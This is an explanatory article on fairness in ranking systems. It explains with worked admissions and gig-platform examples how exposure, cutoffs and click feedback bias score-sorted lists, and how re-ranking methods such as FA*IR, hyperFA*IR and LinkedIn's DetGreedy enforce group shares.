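# Fair ranking: how score-sorted lists become biased, how re-ranking and fair training try to correct them, and what the corrections achieve

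## What a ranking system does with a score

Fair ranking is a field of computer science that studies how ranked lists affect the people and things in them. Search engines, job platforms, online shops and admissions offices produce such lists, mostly by giving each entry a score and sorting by it. People look mainly at the top of a list, so the order affects whether a job applicant gets an interview or a host on a rental site finds guests, as Singh and Joachims pointed out in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018).

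Fair-ranking researchers look for differences in treatment that seem unjustified and design ways to reduce them. Most of the work is recent. In *Fairness in Search Systems*, Fang, Singh and Tao (2024) counted 7 papers on fairness in search from 2014 and 51 from 2023.

### From features to a sorted list

A ranking system starts with features, which are recorded facts about each candidate (a person or an item), such as grades or years of experience. It uses these features to compute a relevance score, a single number for how well the candidate suits the query (the search or task at hand). It then sorts the candidates from highest score to lowest. The first k places in the list are called a prefix, or top-k.

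*Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of the field by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), uses eight invented university applicants as its running example. Each has school grades, a verbal test result and a maths test result on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the three. An admissions officer interviews the top four, in order of score.

| Place | Candidate | Sex | Race | Grades | Verbal | Maths | Score | Weight of place |
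|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | male | White | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 1.00 |
| 2 | c | male | Asian | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.63 |
| 3 | d | female | White | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 0.50 |
| 4 | e | male | White | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 5 | f | female | Asian | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.39 |
| 6 | k | female | Black | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0.36 |
| 7 | l | male | Black | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 8 | o | female | White | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.32 |

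(The last column is a common estimate of how much attention each place attracts, 1/log₂(i+1) for place i.)

The officer chooses the formula, but a machine-learning model can instead work out the score from past cases, an approach called learning to rank. Developers collect training data, such as the features of former students and how well each did, and fit a function that reproduces those results with as little error as possible. They test it on cases they held back, and if the errors are small enough, the university uses it on new applicants. The survey also gives predicted scores of this kind for two families of subjects, and they rank the candidates very differently. Candidate k, sixth by the formula, comes last in predicted performance in science, technology, engineering and maths, and first in the humanities.

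*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes training methods that reward a model only for scoring relevant items above irrelevant ones, regardless of the actual scores. An item that such a model scores 8 ranks above one it scores 4, but isn't necessarily twice as relevant, so these scores are poorly suited to any rule that allocates attention in proportion to score.

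Large search systems add stages before and after the ranking model. In the pipeline that Fang and colleagues describe, a retrieval step first cuts the collection down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. The ranking model orders those, and a re-ranking module often then adjusts the order for variety or for business reasons. A fairness correction at the ranking stage cannot help a candidate the retrieval step has already dropped.

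### What the list is worth to the searcher

Utility measures how good a list is for the person who uses it. The simplest version adds up the scores in the top k and ignores their order. With $Y_i$ for the score of the candidate in place $i$:

$$U^k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} Y_i$$

For the four interviewees this gives 14 + 12 + 11 + 10 = 47. The more common version discounts each score by its place, because a strong candidate does the searcher more good near the top:

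$$U^k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{Y_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Now the top four are worth 14/1 + 12/1.58 + 11/2 + 10/2.32, or about 31.4.

Suppose the officer wants women to get half the interviews because they make up half the applicants. Only one of the top four is a woman. The survey's remedy is to swap e and f, which gives two women and two men. The swap lowers plain utility from 47 to 45 and discounted utility from 31.4 to 30.5. Researchers call this drop the utility loss. The men's part of the plain sum falls from 36 to 26, while the women's rises from 11 to 19.

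A learned ranking also has to come close to the right order, and the usual measure of that is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). To compute it, take the order the model predicts, add up the candidates' true scores with the logarithmic discount, and divide by the same sum for the ideal order, in which the true scores run from highest to lowest. A perfect order gets 1. (The formula in the survey has predicted scores in the numerator, which must be a slip, since a model could then raise its own mark by inflating its predictions.)

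A ranking can have an nDCG close to 1 and still put applicants in the wrong order. In another of the survey's examples, developers train a model on six of the applicants, among whom no woman outscores a man. They then test it on the other two, d and l, whose true scores for this task are 8 and 6. The model has learned the pattern and places the man, l, first. Its nDCG is (6 + 8/1.58) / (8 + 6/1.58), or 0.94, although it got the only comparison in the test wrong.

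### The Probability Ranking Principle

The standard justification for sorting by score is the Probability Ranking Principle, given in full in *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a chapter of van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval*. Under this principle, a system's overall effectiveness for its user is the best obtainable from its data if it answers each request by listing documents in decreasing order of their probability of relevance, estimated as accurately as those data allow. Van Rijsbergen reports that Robertson credited the idea to W. S. Cooper, though M. E. Maron had already claimed in 1964 that such an order was optimal. According to *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023), sorting by probability of relevance is still by far the most common way to compute a ranking.

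The proof for discounted utility is short. Let $v(i)$ be the weight of place $i$, falling from the top of the list to the bottom, and suppose that somewhere a candidate with score $u_a$ stands in place $i$ above a candidate with a higher score $u_b$ in place $j$. Exchanging the two changes utility by

$$(v(i) - v(j)) \times (u_b - u_a),$$

and both factors are positive, so the exchange is always an improvement. Keep making such exchanges and the list ends up sorted. The exact shape of $v$ does not matter as long as it falls with rank, a point Singh and Joachims make for a wide family of utility measures.

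The argument assumes that each document's relevance is independent of the others. Two reports of the same event may both be highly relevant, but a reader who has finished one gains little from the other. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, which set out the principle's conditions, regarded this document-by-document approach as the major problem and concluded that the principle fails where its assumptions do. The argument also requires sound estimates. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) accepts the principle when estimates are unbiased and certain, but argues that it treats candidates unfairly when the system is unsure of their merit.

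A more basic limit is that the principle is based only on what is best for the searcher and leaves out the interests of the candidates. This mattered little when the candidates were library books, but Singh and Joachims doubt that it is good enough when they are people looking for work.

### Attention as the thing that gets divided

Position bias is the tendency of viewers to look at and choose items in higher places more often, regardless of what those items are. Fang and colleagues define it for place k as the probability that someone who views the list examines the item in that place. Operators can measure it with eye tracking, or estimate it by swapping items between places and comparing the clicks.

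A candidate's exposure is the attention it can expect to receive because of its place. The general formula allows for a system that does not always show the same list:

$$\text{Exposure}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[v(\text{rank}_\tau(a))\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is one particular ordering and $\pi$ gives the probability that the system shows it. In a fixed list, a candidate's exposure is the weight of its place. Under stochastic ranking, the system draws the order at random from $\pi$, and a candidate's exposure is the average weight of the places it could take. If the admissions software tossed a coin to decide whether c or d came second, each would have an exposure of about 0.57, midway between the weights for second and third place. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) expresses the utility of a ranking as the sum of each candidate's exposure times its relevance,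 so changing exposure for the candidates' sake directly affects how useful the ranking is to the searcher.

With the weights in the table, the four men have an average exposure of 0.60 and the four women 0.39, about 35% less. Whether the women's exposure is too low depends on their merit, which in this literature means whatever a candidate should receive exposure for. Most methods that use merit equate it with the relevance score. The women's average score is 7.5, about 29% below the men's 10.5, so by this measure the gap in exposure is close to the gap in merit.

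However, the result depends on the weights. Zehlike and colleagues note that attention may fall off geometrically instead of logarithmically, and that researchers have not agreed on a definition of exposure. If attention halves with every step down the list, the women get 79% less exposure than the men, even though the scores and order are the same. A claim that a list divides exposure fairly therefore means little unless the attention model is specified.

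### Why a ranking is not a row of separate decisions

Much of the earlier research on algorithmic fairness dealt with classification, in which a system gives each person a label such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it". In the textbook case, the decisions are separate. If every applicant will repay, the bank can lend to all of them, and correcting the decision for one applicant need not make another worse off.

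Only one candidate can be first in a ranking. Ekstrand and colleagues compare the places to what economists call rivalrous goods, which one person's use denies to others. When f moves up to fourth place, e drops to fifth and loses the interview, although nothing about e has changed. Every fairness correction to a ranking likewise moves someone down.

Search systems have an advantage over the bank because they usually rank the same candidates many times, for different searchers or at different times. A candidate who ranks low in one list can rank higher in the next, so a thousand lists together may meet a requirement that no single list could. The admissions officer, who draws up one list a year, doesn't have this option.

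### Fair to whom

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar candidates similarly. Group fairness compares sets of candidates who share an attribute such as sex or race, and checks in particular the treatment of a protected group, often one that has suffered discrimination. Exposure can serve for either. Zehlike and colleagues measure individual unfairness as the difference in exposure between two candidates, and group unfairness as the difference between two groups' averages:

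$$D(G_1, G_2) = \left| \frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{a \in G_1} \text{Exposure}(a) - \frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{b \in G_2} \text{Exposure}(b) \right|$$

The two ideas can conflict. Swapping e and f satisfies the officer's rule on sex, but e had the higher score and can fairly object. The choice of groups also matters. The new top four has two women and two men but still no Black candidate, even though two of the eight applicants are Black.

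All of this concerns fairness to those being ranked. Fairness to searchers, such as whether a search engine serves women as well as it serves men, is a separate matter. The same person can be in either role. When a job seeker browses vacancies, the job seeker is the searcher and employers are ranked. When a recruiter searches profiles, the job seeker is ranked. Researchers often call searchers "consumers" and those being ranked "providers".

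### Where a correction can enter

In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues classify corrections by how they handle groups, which type of bias they address, what idea of fairness they serve and where in the process they act. Some methods can handle only groups defined by one attribute with two values, while others take several attributes at once. The survey sorts biases into those that society has already put into the data, those that come from the technology and those that emerge in use.

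What counts as fair often depends on how far one trusts the score. One view, "what you see is what you get", holds that the features measure people's real qualities with little distortion, so it is enough to treat equal scores equally. The opposing view, "we are all equal", holds that group differences in the scores come from biased measurement, so a fair procedure should even out the results. The scores cannot show which view is right, because people's real qualities can't be observed directly. Choosing a method therefore means taking a position on this question, and the survey criticizes papers for not always making their assumptions clear.

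For learned rankings there are three points of intervention:

- Pre-processing changes the training data before developers train the model, and so deals early with bias that the data already contain.
- In-processing builds a fairness goal into the training itself. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025), for instance, adds a penalty for unequal average exposure to the quantity that training minimises.
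- Post-processing, or re-ranking, reorders the finished list and leaves the scores alone.

Where a formula sets the score, the officer can likewise adjust the scores, change the formula or rearrange the result. Of the three options for learned rankings, only re-ranking can guarantee a protected group its share of visibility, because a model that was fair on its training data may not be fair on new candidates. Re-ranking is also the most exposed to legal challenge. The survey cites the United States case *Ricci v. DeStefano* for the concern that the law may forbid intervening at the moment of decision.

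Most methods pursue one of two goals. Representation constraints set a minimum or maximum number of members of each group in each prefix of the list. Exposure-based fairness governs how groups or individuals share the total exposure, so more exposure in one place can make up for less in another.

A list can meet one goal and miss the other. If the officer also moves d above c, the top four become b, d, c, f, and the number of women in each prefix is as close to half as possible. The discounted utility is 30.4, one point below the original. But if the rest of the list is unchanged, the women's average exposure is still 22% below the men's.

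## How sorting by one score produces a biased list

In the admissions example, the women's lower exposure followed from their lower scores. But a list can also favour one group much more than the scores do, and the scores themselves can be wrong. Zehlike and colleagues sort the causes using a 1996 scheme by Friedman and Nissenbaum. Pre-existing bias comes from society and exists before anyone builds the system. Technical bias comes from the system's own constraints, such as how many results fit on a screen. Emergent bias develops once people start using the system. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) recommends the full scheme because some risks are not in the data when developers collect it. One list can have all three kinds of bias, and each can make the others worse.

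### Disadvantage already in the score

American colleges commonly rank applicants partly by their scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test. Zehlike and colleagues use the SAT as their example of pre-existing bias, citing figures from a Brookings Institution report on the 2015 results. The average maths score was 511 out of 800. Asian students averaged 598, White students 534, Latino students 457 and Black students 428. Black and Latino students' scores clustered near the bottom and Asian students' near the top, while White students' scores were closer to a normal curve. Zehlike and colleagues note that people often attribute these gaps to racial and class inequalities that begin early in life.

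A college that sorts by these scores applies the same formula to everyone, but the list still reflects whatever caused the gap. There are at least two possible causes. Worse schooling may have left some students knowing less maths when they sit the test, in which case the score accurately measures the result of an injustice. Or the test may understate what some students can do. The survey quotes Khan and colleagues' argument that scores overstate the potential of students who can afford a lot of test preparation and understate the potential of those who can't. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) cites research which found that the SAT's verbal questions work differently for African American students, so the results may not validly measure their ability.

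Sorting treats the two cases the same way. The list is also the same whether the error comes from a test or from a person, such as an interviewer whose implicit bias (an unconscious tendency to mark one group down) lowers some candidates' scores.

### What a cutoff does to a small gap

Most rankings have a cutoff, which magnifies any gap already in the scores. The admissions officer interviews four people, for example, and a recruiter may read only the first page of results.

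Suppose two groups are the same size and each has normally distributed scores with the same spread, but the averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart. This is a modest difference, and about 38% of the lower group score above the higher group's average. Place the cutoff $c$ standard deviations above the higher group's average, and write $\Phi$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. The lower group's share of everyone above the cutoff is then

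$$\frac{1-\Phi(c+0.3)}{[1-\Phi(c+0.3)] + [1-\Phi(c)]}$$

| Cutoff | Higher group above it | Lower group above it | Lower group's share of those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher group's average | 50.0% | 38.2% | 43% |
| 1 deviation above | 15.9% | 9.7% | 38% |
| 2 deviations above | 2.28% | 1.07% | 32% |
| 3 deviations above | 0.13% | 0.05% | 26% |

The lower group's share keeps falling at higher scores because the tail of a normal curve thins out faster the further out it goes. At a score $x$ standard deviations above the higher group's average, there are $e^{-0.3x-0.045}$ lower-group candidates for each higher-group candidate. That is about 96 per 100 at the average and 52 per 100 two standard deviations above it.

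Two employers can therefore use the same scores for the same people and get quite different lists, with a smaller share of the lower-scoring group on the more selective employer's list. If the 0.3 gap is entirely measurement error, the lower-scoring group should hold half the places at every cutoff, but at a cutoff of two standard deviations it loses more than a third of those places.

The exact percentages depend on the scores following normal curves with equal spreads, and the SAT scores above do not fit that pattern. A separate problem arises when scores are less certain for some groups than for others.

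### From a score gap to an exposure gap

Candidates who make the cutoff still compete for attention. *Fair ranking*, a critical review of the field by Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), illustrates this with four workers on a gig platform. They are equally suitable for a job, but the platform trained its model on biased historical data, so the model gives them slightly different scores. The example assumes that attention halves with each step down the list.

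| Place | Worker | Group | Score | Expected attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | blue | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | blue | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 3 | C | red | 0.90 | 0.125 |
| 4 | D | red | 0.89 | 0.0625 |

The blue workers average 0.915 and the red workers 0.895, a difference of about 2%. In total, the blue group gets 0.75 of the attention and the red group 0.1875, which is 75% less.

Because sorting uses only the order of the scores, the size of the score gap doesn't affect this result. The red workers would get the same 0.1875 whether they scored 0.9099 and 0.9098 or 0.2 and 0.1. A platform can therefore have a very accurate model by the usual measures and still divide attention very unequally if the model's small errors mostly go against the same group.

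With the logarithmic weights from the admissions example, the red group's exposure would be 43% below the blue group's instead of 75%. This 43% gap is still about twenty times the gap in average scores.

Even if the platform corrected the scores and gave all four workers 0.92, it would still have to put someone first, and employers might take the order as a sign of quality. Zehlike and colleagues count this as a technical bias of any ranking that doesn't allow ties. In this example, first place attracts more attention than the other three places together, so no fixed order can give the two groups equal exposure. The most equal split puts one group in first and last place, which gives it an exposure of 0.5625, compared with 0.375 for the other group.

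Technical bias can also get into the scores, as it did when the admissions model learned from a sample in which, by chance, no woman outscored a man.

### Clicks that become scores

Many platforms use clicks as evidence of relevance, so the order of one list can influence the scores used to sort the next. Suppose the four workers appear in the order above in 1,000 searches, and employers click on one in ten of the profiles they look at, regardless of whose they are. About 500 employers look at A and 50 click, while about 60 look at D and 6 click. If the platform measures relevance by clicks per search, A seems about eight times as relevant as D, although the original model scored them only 0.03 apart and they are in fact equally relevant.

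By this stage, cleaning up the historical data that caused the first error no longer helps, because the new data show the same order more strongly. The platform could instead divide each worker's clicks by the number of employers who probably looked at the profile. In the example, this gives everybody the correct rate of one in ten. But the method needs a good estimate of how attention declines down the list, and it assumes that employers judge a profile the same way wherever it appears.

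Patro and colleagues give reasons to doubt that second assumption. People are more likely to choose something they see others have chosen, and seeing an item may change what they prefer. A worker who gets the first jobs also gets the first sales and the first customers, so some of the advantage becomes real. Patro and colleagues call this a first-exposed advantage and warn that small sellers who miss out on early exposure may not survive.

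This is emergent bias, because it appears only after people start using the list. Zehlike and colleagues add that searchers trust a system to put the best results at the top, and that the top results then shape their idea of what a good answer looks like. They say this could lead to a market in which one product takes nearly everything. How far a platform moves in that direction depends on how heavily it weights clicks and how often it updates the scores.

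### Scores recovered from comparisons

Some systems rank people from comparisons instead of scores. A hiring platform might show experts two CVs at a time, ask which is stronger, and use a program to combine thousands of answers into one ranked list. Researchers call this ranking recovery. Comparisons tend to be more consistent than ratings on a scale, but the list can still be biased by the experts' judgements and by which pairs they are shown.

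Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2024), in *Fair Pairs*, separated these two sources in a simulation. The team published a revised version in 2026, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis, reprints it. They created 400 people in two equal groups, one "privileged" and one "unprivileged", and drew everyone's true skill from the same normal distribution. Judges in the simulation saw the privileged group's skills correctly. For the unprivileged group, the researchers added a bias to each score, so that judges perceived these people as less skilled than they were. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the perceived scores of two people, the first wins the comparison with probability

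$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{s_j-s_i}}$$

Two people with equal perceived scores each win half of their comparisons. If a judge perceives one of two equally skilled people as 1.1 points worse, that person loses 75% of the comparisons. The team chose the settings so that, on average, the stronger person would win 75% of comparisons, and so would the privileged person in a mixed pair.

In each round the simulation selected 20% of the people, paired them at random and recorded the winners. After 500 rounds this gives 20,000 comparisons, enough to cover at most a quarter of the 79,800 possible pairs. The researchers selected people in three ways:

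- Random sampling gave everyone the same chance.
- Oversampling took three quarters of the people from the unprivileged group, as an organiser might do to give that group more chances to compete.
- Rank-based sampling favoured people who were already near the top, which imitates platforms where popular candidates attract more comparisons or successful people are keener to compete again.

They then recovered the ranking with several programs. David's Score adds up each person's wins and losses and adjusts for how well the opponents did. RankCentrality follows a random walk from losers to winners and ranks people by how often the walk visits them. GNNRank uses a neural network to place people with similar results close together. None of these uses group membership. For every list, the researchers measured the gap in exposure between the groups. They also measured the error, which counts pairs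 in the wrong order and gives more weight to pairs whose true skills are far apart.

The biased judgements pushed the unprivileged group down the list, even though the groups had the same distribution of skill. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct this, because the programs estimate perceived skill and more data only makes that estimate more precise.

The choice of pairs had a different effect. With random sampling and oversampling, the programs were about equally accurate for both groups. With rank-based sampling, they made larger errors for the unprivileged group. Biased judgements had put more people from the privileged group near the top. In a loop like the one with clicks, those people were then compared more often, which left the programs with less information about everyone else.

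Oversampling raised the unprivileged group's exposure with David's Score and RankCentrality, in some cases closing the gap. But RankCentrality moved the oversampled group towards both ends of the list, placing more of its members near the top, where exposure is highest, and more near the bottom. The benefit also shrank as comparisons accumulated, and the researchers advise against relying on oversampling.

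They also tested the programs on real judgements, using a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the older person in each of about 250,000 pairs of photographs. Age is useful because the true answer does not depend on the judges. The researchers corrected many wrong labels and, for the 2026 version, kept equal numbers of men and women at each age, which left 4,806 pictures. The workers tended to see women as younger than men of the same age. All three programs placed too many men near the top and made larger errors for women, and this time oversampling women did not close the exposure gap.

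One program in the study, Fairness-Aware PageRank, does use group membership. It is a variant of Google's early method for ranking web pages and gives each group the same total relevance. In the simulations with bias, it was more accurate than the other recovery programs, though it slightly overcorrected exposure. Ahnert and colleagues explain that the program and the simulation both treat the two groups as equally skilled. On the photographs, where the bias was much smaller, Fairness-Aware PageRank was less accurate than the programs that ignore groups.

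### Why a score gap does not prove bias

Ahnert and colleagues could measure bias because they knew the true skills in the simulation and had dates of birth for the people in the photographs. A college or an employer has no record of true merit, so it must make an assumption about how scores relate to merit.

Friedler and colleagues formally define the two opposing views introduced earlier, "what you see is what you get" and "we are all equal". Their "construct space" contains the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, such as intelligence or knowledge of a job. The "observed space" contains what someone can record instead, such as an IQ score or years of experience. In each space, a distance measures how alike two people are.

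Under "what you see is what you get", measurement barely changes the distance between any two people. If $d(p,q)$ is the true distance between two people and $\hat{d}(\hat{p},\hat{q})$ the distance between their records, then

$$|d(p,q)-\hat{d}(\hat{p},\hat{q})| \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. "We are all equal" concerns the true qualities of groups, which must have almost the same distribution for any two groups $X_i$ and $X_j$:

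$$W(X_i,X_j) < \varepsilon$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance the members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's.

The two assumptions conflict only when there is a gap between the groups' scores, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out. White students averaged 106 points more than Black students on the SAT maths section. If what you see is what you get, the groups differed by about that much in the ability the college cares about, and sorting by score treats them correctly. If the groups are equal, all 106 points come from the measurement, and the college should remove them. Intermediate positions are possible, since a biased test can exaggerate a real difference.

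Each assumption supports a different kind of correction. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under the first, treating people with similar records similarly also means treating people with similar true qualities similarly. Under the second, they prove that giving all groups similar results avoids discrimination, meaning that it does not distort the differences between groups more than the differences within them. A college that relies on the wrong assumption does harm. If it evens out the results when the groups really do differ, some members of the stronger group lose places to less qualified applicants. If it sorts by score when the test is biased, the bias carries over into its admissions decisions.

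One might hope that enough data would settle the question. A method in Ferrara's thesis, which he developed with four co-authors, shows why that is difficult. It estimates how strongly each judge favours one group, by adding a bias term to the comparison formula. The perceived score of person $i$ in the eyes of judge $k$ becomes

$$s_i + \theta_k$$

if the person belongs to a chosen reference group, and stays $s_i$ otherwise. Now raise the true score of everyone in the reference group by one point, and make every judge one point more biased against that group. Each sum stays the same, so the model predicts exactly the same comparisons. The data can reveal that one judge is more biased than another, but not how much bias all the judges share.

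Ferrara and his co-authors applied the method to records of 1,000 American law students. They treated three measures as judges: the law school admissions test, undergraduate grades and first-year law school grades. For gender, the estimated biases were small and pointed in different directions. For race, all three were larger and went against non-white students, with values of about 1.5, 0.7 and 1.8. After correcting for these biases, the method produced a list in which the two racial groups were more alike. But a real difference in preparation would have produced the same three values. They acknowledge that it is often hard to tell biased judges from groups with different skills, and they assume that true skills do not differ systematically between groups.

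The law school example also shows the limits of checking a score against later results. First-year grades are another measurement, and the same schools and social conditions may have affected both the grades and the admissions score, so the grades may not show whether the score was fair. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) raises this problem about the recorded outcomes its own fairness method relies on. Those outcomes may or may not be close to people's real qualities, and the available data usually cannot show which.

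Evidence about the measuring process can help more than further scores. Examples include the research on whether SAT verbal questions work the same way for different students, and a comparison of judgements with known ages. Such evidence can show that a measure is biased, but it rarely shows how much of a gap would remain without the bias.

Part of the disagreement is about what people should be held responsible for, rather than about measurement. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we are all equal", in which the groups do differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They describe three aims a college might have: to admit the students who have achieved most by the time they apply, those with the greatest innate potential, or similar proportions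 of applicants from each social class. The third aim requires the equality assumption, while the first two can be held with or without it. Friedler and colleagues draw here on the economist John Roemer, who asks when society should stop equalising people's opportunities and start holding them responsible for their own efforts. Two admissions officers could disagree about this even if they agreed on what every applicant knows.

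## Rules on group shares in every prefix

A college that believes its test underrates one group, or an employer with a legal quota to meet, can leave the scores unchanged and put a representation constraint on the ranked list. A program then re-ranks the candidates so that every prefix satisfies the constraint, with as little loss of utility as possible.

Programs of this kind cannot determine the right share. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) expects the user to know already that the original order is unjustified and to supply a target share, perhaps from a law. Spanish law, for example, requires women to make up at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts.

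### FA\*IR: a test at every place

The rule has to cover every prefix because nobody knows where a searcher will stop reading. The FA\*IR paper reports a search for economists on the job site XING in which women held 27% of the first forty places but only 10% of the first ten.

FA\*IR tests whether chance could explain such a shortage. Imagine a fair process that fills each place by tossing a weighted coin. With probability p it takes the best remaining protected candidate, and otherwise the best remaining candidate from the other group. The number of protected candidates in the first k places then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of getting x or fewer is

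$$F(x; k, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

A prefix with x protected candidates fails if this probability is no higher than a chosen significance level α. Suppose p is 0.5 and α is 0.1. A fair coin leaves the first three places without a protected candidate 12.5% of the time, so such a list passes. It leaves the first four without one only 6.25% of the time, so by fourth place the list needs at least one. The same calculation for each prefix gives this table:

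| First k places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum protected candidates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that a fair list has fewer | – | – | – | 6.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 5.5% |

Each test alone rejects fewer than 10% of fair lists, but a list has to pass all ten. The minimum rises at places 4, 7 and 9, so a list can first fail only at those places. Of all fair lists, 6.25% have no protected candidate by fourth place. Another 3.1% pass there but have only one by seventh place, and 3.5% pass at both places but have only two by ninth. In total, the tests reject 12.9% of fair lists, and this share grows as lists get longer.

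The FA\*IR program does this calculation for a list of any length, then searches for a smaller significance level per test that brings the total back to 10%. For p = 0.5, the corrected level is 0.0313 for 40 places, 0.0207 for 100 and 0.0096 for 1,000. The textbook correction for independent tests would give about 0.001 for 100 places, which is far too lenient because neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their candidates and so tend to pass or fail together.

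The correction makes the rule looser. In a list of 40, the minimum numbers of women in the top one through top ten become 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so a top ten with two women can pass even though the target share is half.

To build a list that passes, FA\*IR sorts the protected candidates into one queue by score and everyone else into another. At each place, if the list would otherwise fall below the table's minimum, it takes the first candidate in the protected queue. If not, it takes whichever queue's first candidate has the higher score. With the uncorrected table above, the XING list of economists would keep its one woman in first place and the five men after her. The next woman would move up to seventh place and another to ninth.

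Zehlike and colleagues prove that, among all lists that pass the tests and keep each group in score order, this merging minimises the largest score gap between a candidate left out and a weaker one let in. Subject to that, it minimises the largest gap between a listed candidate and a weaker one placed above them. Both criteria measure the worst individual case, not the average.

A candidate can lose many places even when nDCG, the usual measure of a ranking's utility, barely falls. One experiment ranked about 18,000 people by their scores from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, with the lowest predicted risk first. FA\*IR raised the share of African Americans in the top 1,000 from 25% to 46% and lowered nDCG only to 0.986, but the largest drop for any candidate was 319 places. A rival method, which gives each protected candidate the score found at the same percentile of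 the other group, raised the share to 51%, with an nDCG of 0.978 and a largest drop of 393 places. In four of the ten experiments, the original list already passed FA\*IR's test, so FA\*IR changed nothing.

### When the pool is small

FA\*IR's coin ignores who is left in the pool. If there are only three protected candidates and all three are already on the list, the coin can still call for a fourth. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, replace the coin with a random shuffle of the actual candidates. If the pool has n candidates, of whom $n_p$ are protected, the number of protected candidates in the first k places follows a hypergeometric distribution:

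$$P(Y_k = y) = \frac{\binom{n_p}{y}\binom{n-n_p}{k-y}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Four of the eight university applicants are women. If a fair coin decided the gender of the person in each place, the first three would all be men 12.5% of the time. If the eight applicants were shuffled at random, this would happen in 4 of 56 cases, or 7.1%, because each man placed makes the next person more likely to be a woman. At a significance level of 0.1, a ranking with three men at the top therefore passes FA\*IR's uncorrected test but fails the hypergeometric test.

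Shuffled lists vary less than coin-tossed ones, so the same shortage of protected candidates is stronger evidence of unfairness under the shuffle model. If 30 of 100 candidates are protected, the top 50 should contain 15 on average under either model, but the standard deviation is 3.2 with the coin and 2.3 with the shuffle. The difference starts to matter when the prefix covers more than about a tenth of the pool or the protected group has only a few members. It doesn't matter for the first ten results from a search engine that indexes billions of pages, and Cartier van Dissel and colleagues recommend the binomial test there.

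The program corrects for multiple tests by simulation. It shuffles the pool many times, finds the prefix with the strongest evidence of unfairness in each shuffle, and sets the significance level of each test so that 10% of the shuffles fail at least one test. An estimate accurate to one part in a thousand takes about 1.5 million shuffles. The re-ranking works as in FA\*IR, but with the new minimums.

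A shuffled list has the same statistical properties from either end, so a two-sided test of the top k also tests the rest of the list. The team ran two-sided tests on student rankings from a university that had recently admitted more low-income students. In one cohort, roughly the bottom 30% of the list contained only men. Fewer than 2% of shuffles were as extreme, so the hypergeometric test flagged the list, but the binomial test did not.

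A target above the group's share of the pool can produce the same pattern. If 30 of 100 candidates are protected and the coin picks them half the time, they run out by about place 60, leaving none for the last 40 places. hyperFA\*IR instead weights each protected candidate more heavily in the draw, by a factor of 2.33 in this case, so that their share starts at half and falls towards the pool's 30% further down the list.

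### LinkedIn's floors and ceilings

Significance tests are hard to explain to recruiters. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a simpler rule that they developed at LinkedIn, under which every prefix must match the target as closely as whole numbers allow. If group a has a target share $p_a$, the number of its members in the first k places must satisfy

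$$\lfloor p_a k \rfloor \le \text{count}_k(a) \le \lceil p_a k \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and rounding up. The rule makes no allowance for chance, which makes it much stricter than FA\*IR. For the eight applicants and a target of half, the minimums compare as follows, with both tests at a significance level of 0.1 and no correction:

| First k places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
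|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the list sorted by score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| FA\*IR minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| hyperFA\*IR minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| LinkedIn minimum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The officer's original list passes both tests at every place. Under LinkedIn's rule it fails at places 2 and 4.

DetGreedy, the simplest of the LinkedIn algorithms, fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum. Among the eight applicants, b has the highest score and comes first. Second place must go to a woman, so DetGreedy takes d ahead of c. Third place goes to c, who has the highest remaining score, and fourth place goes to f because the list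 must then include another woman.

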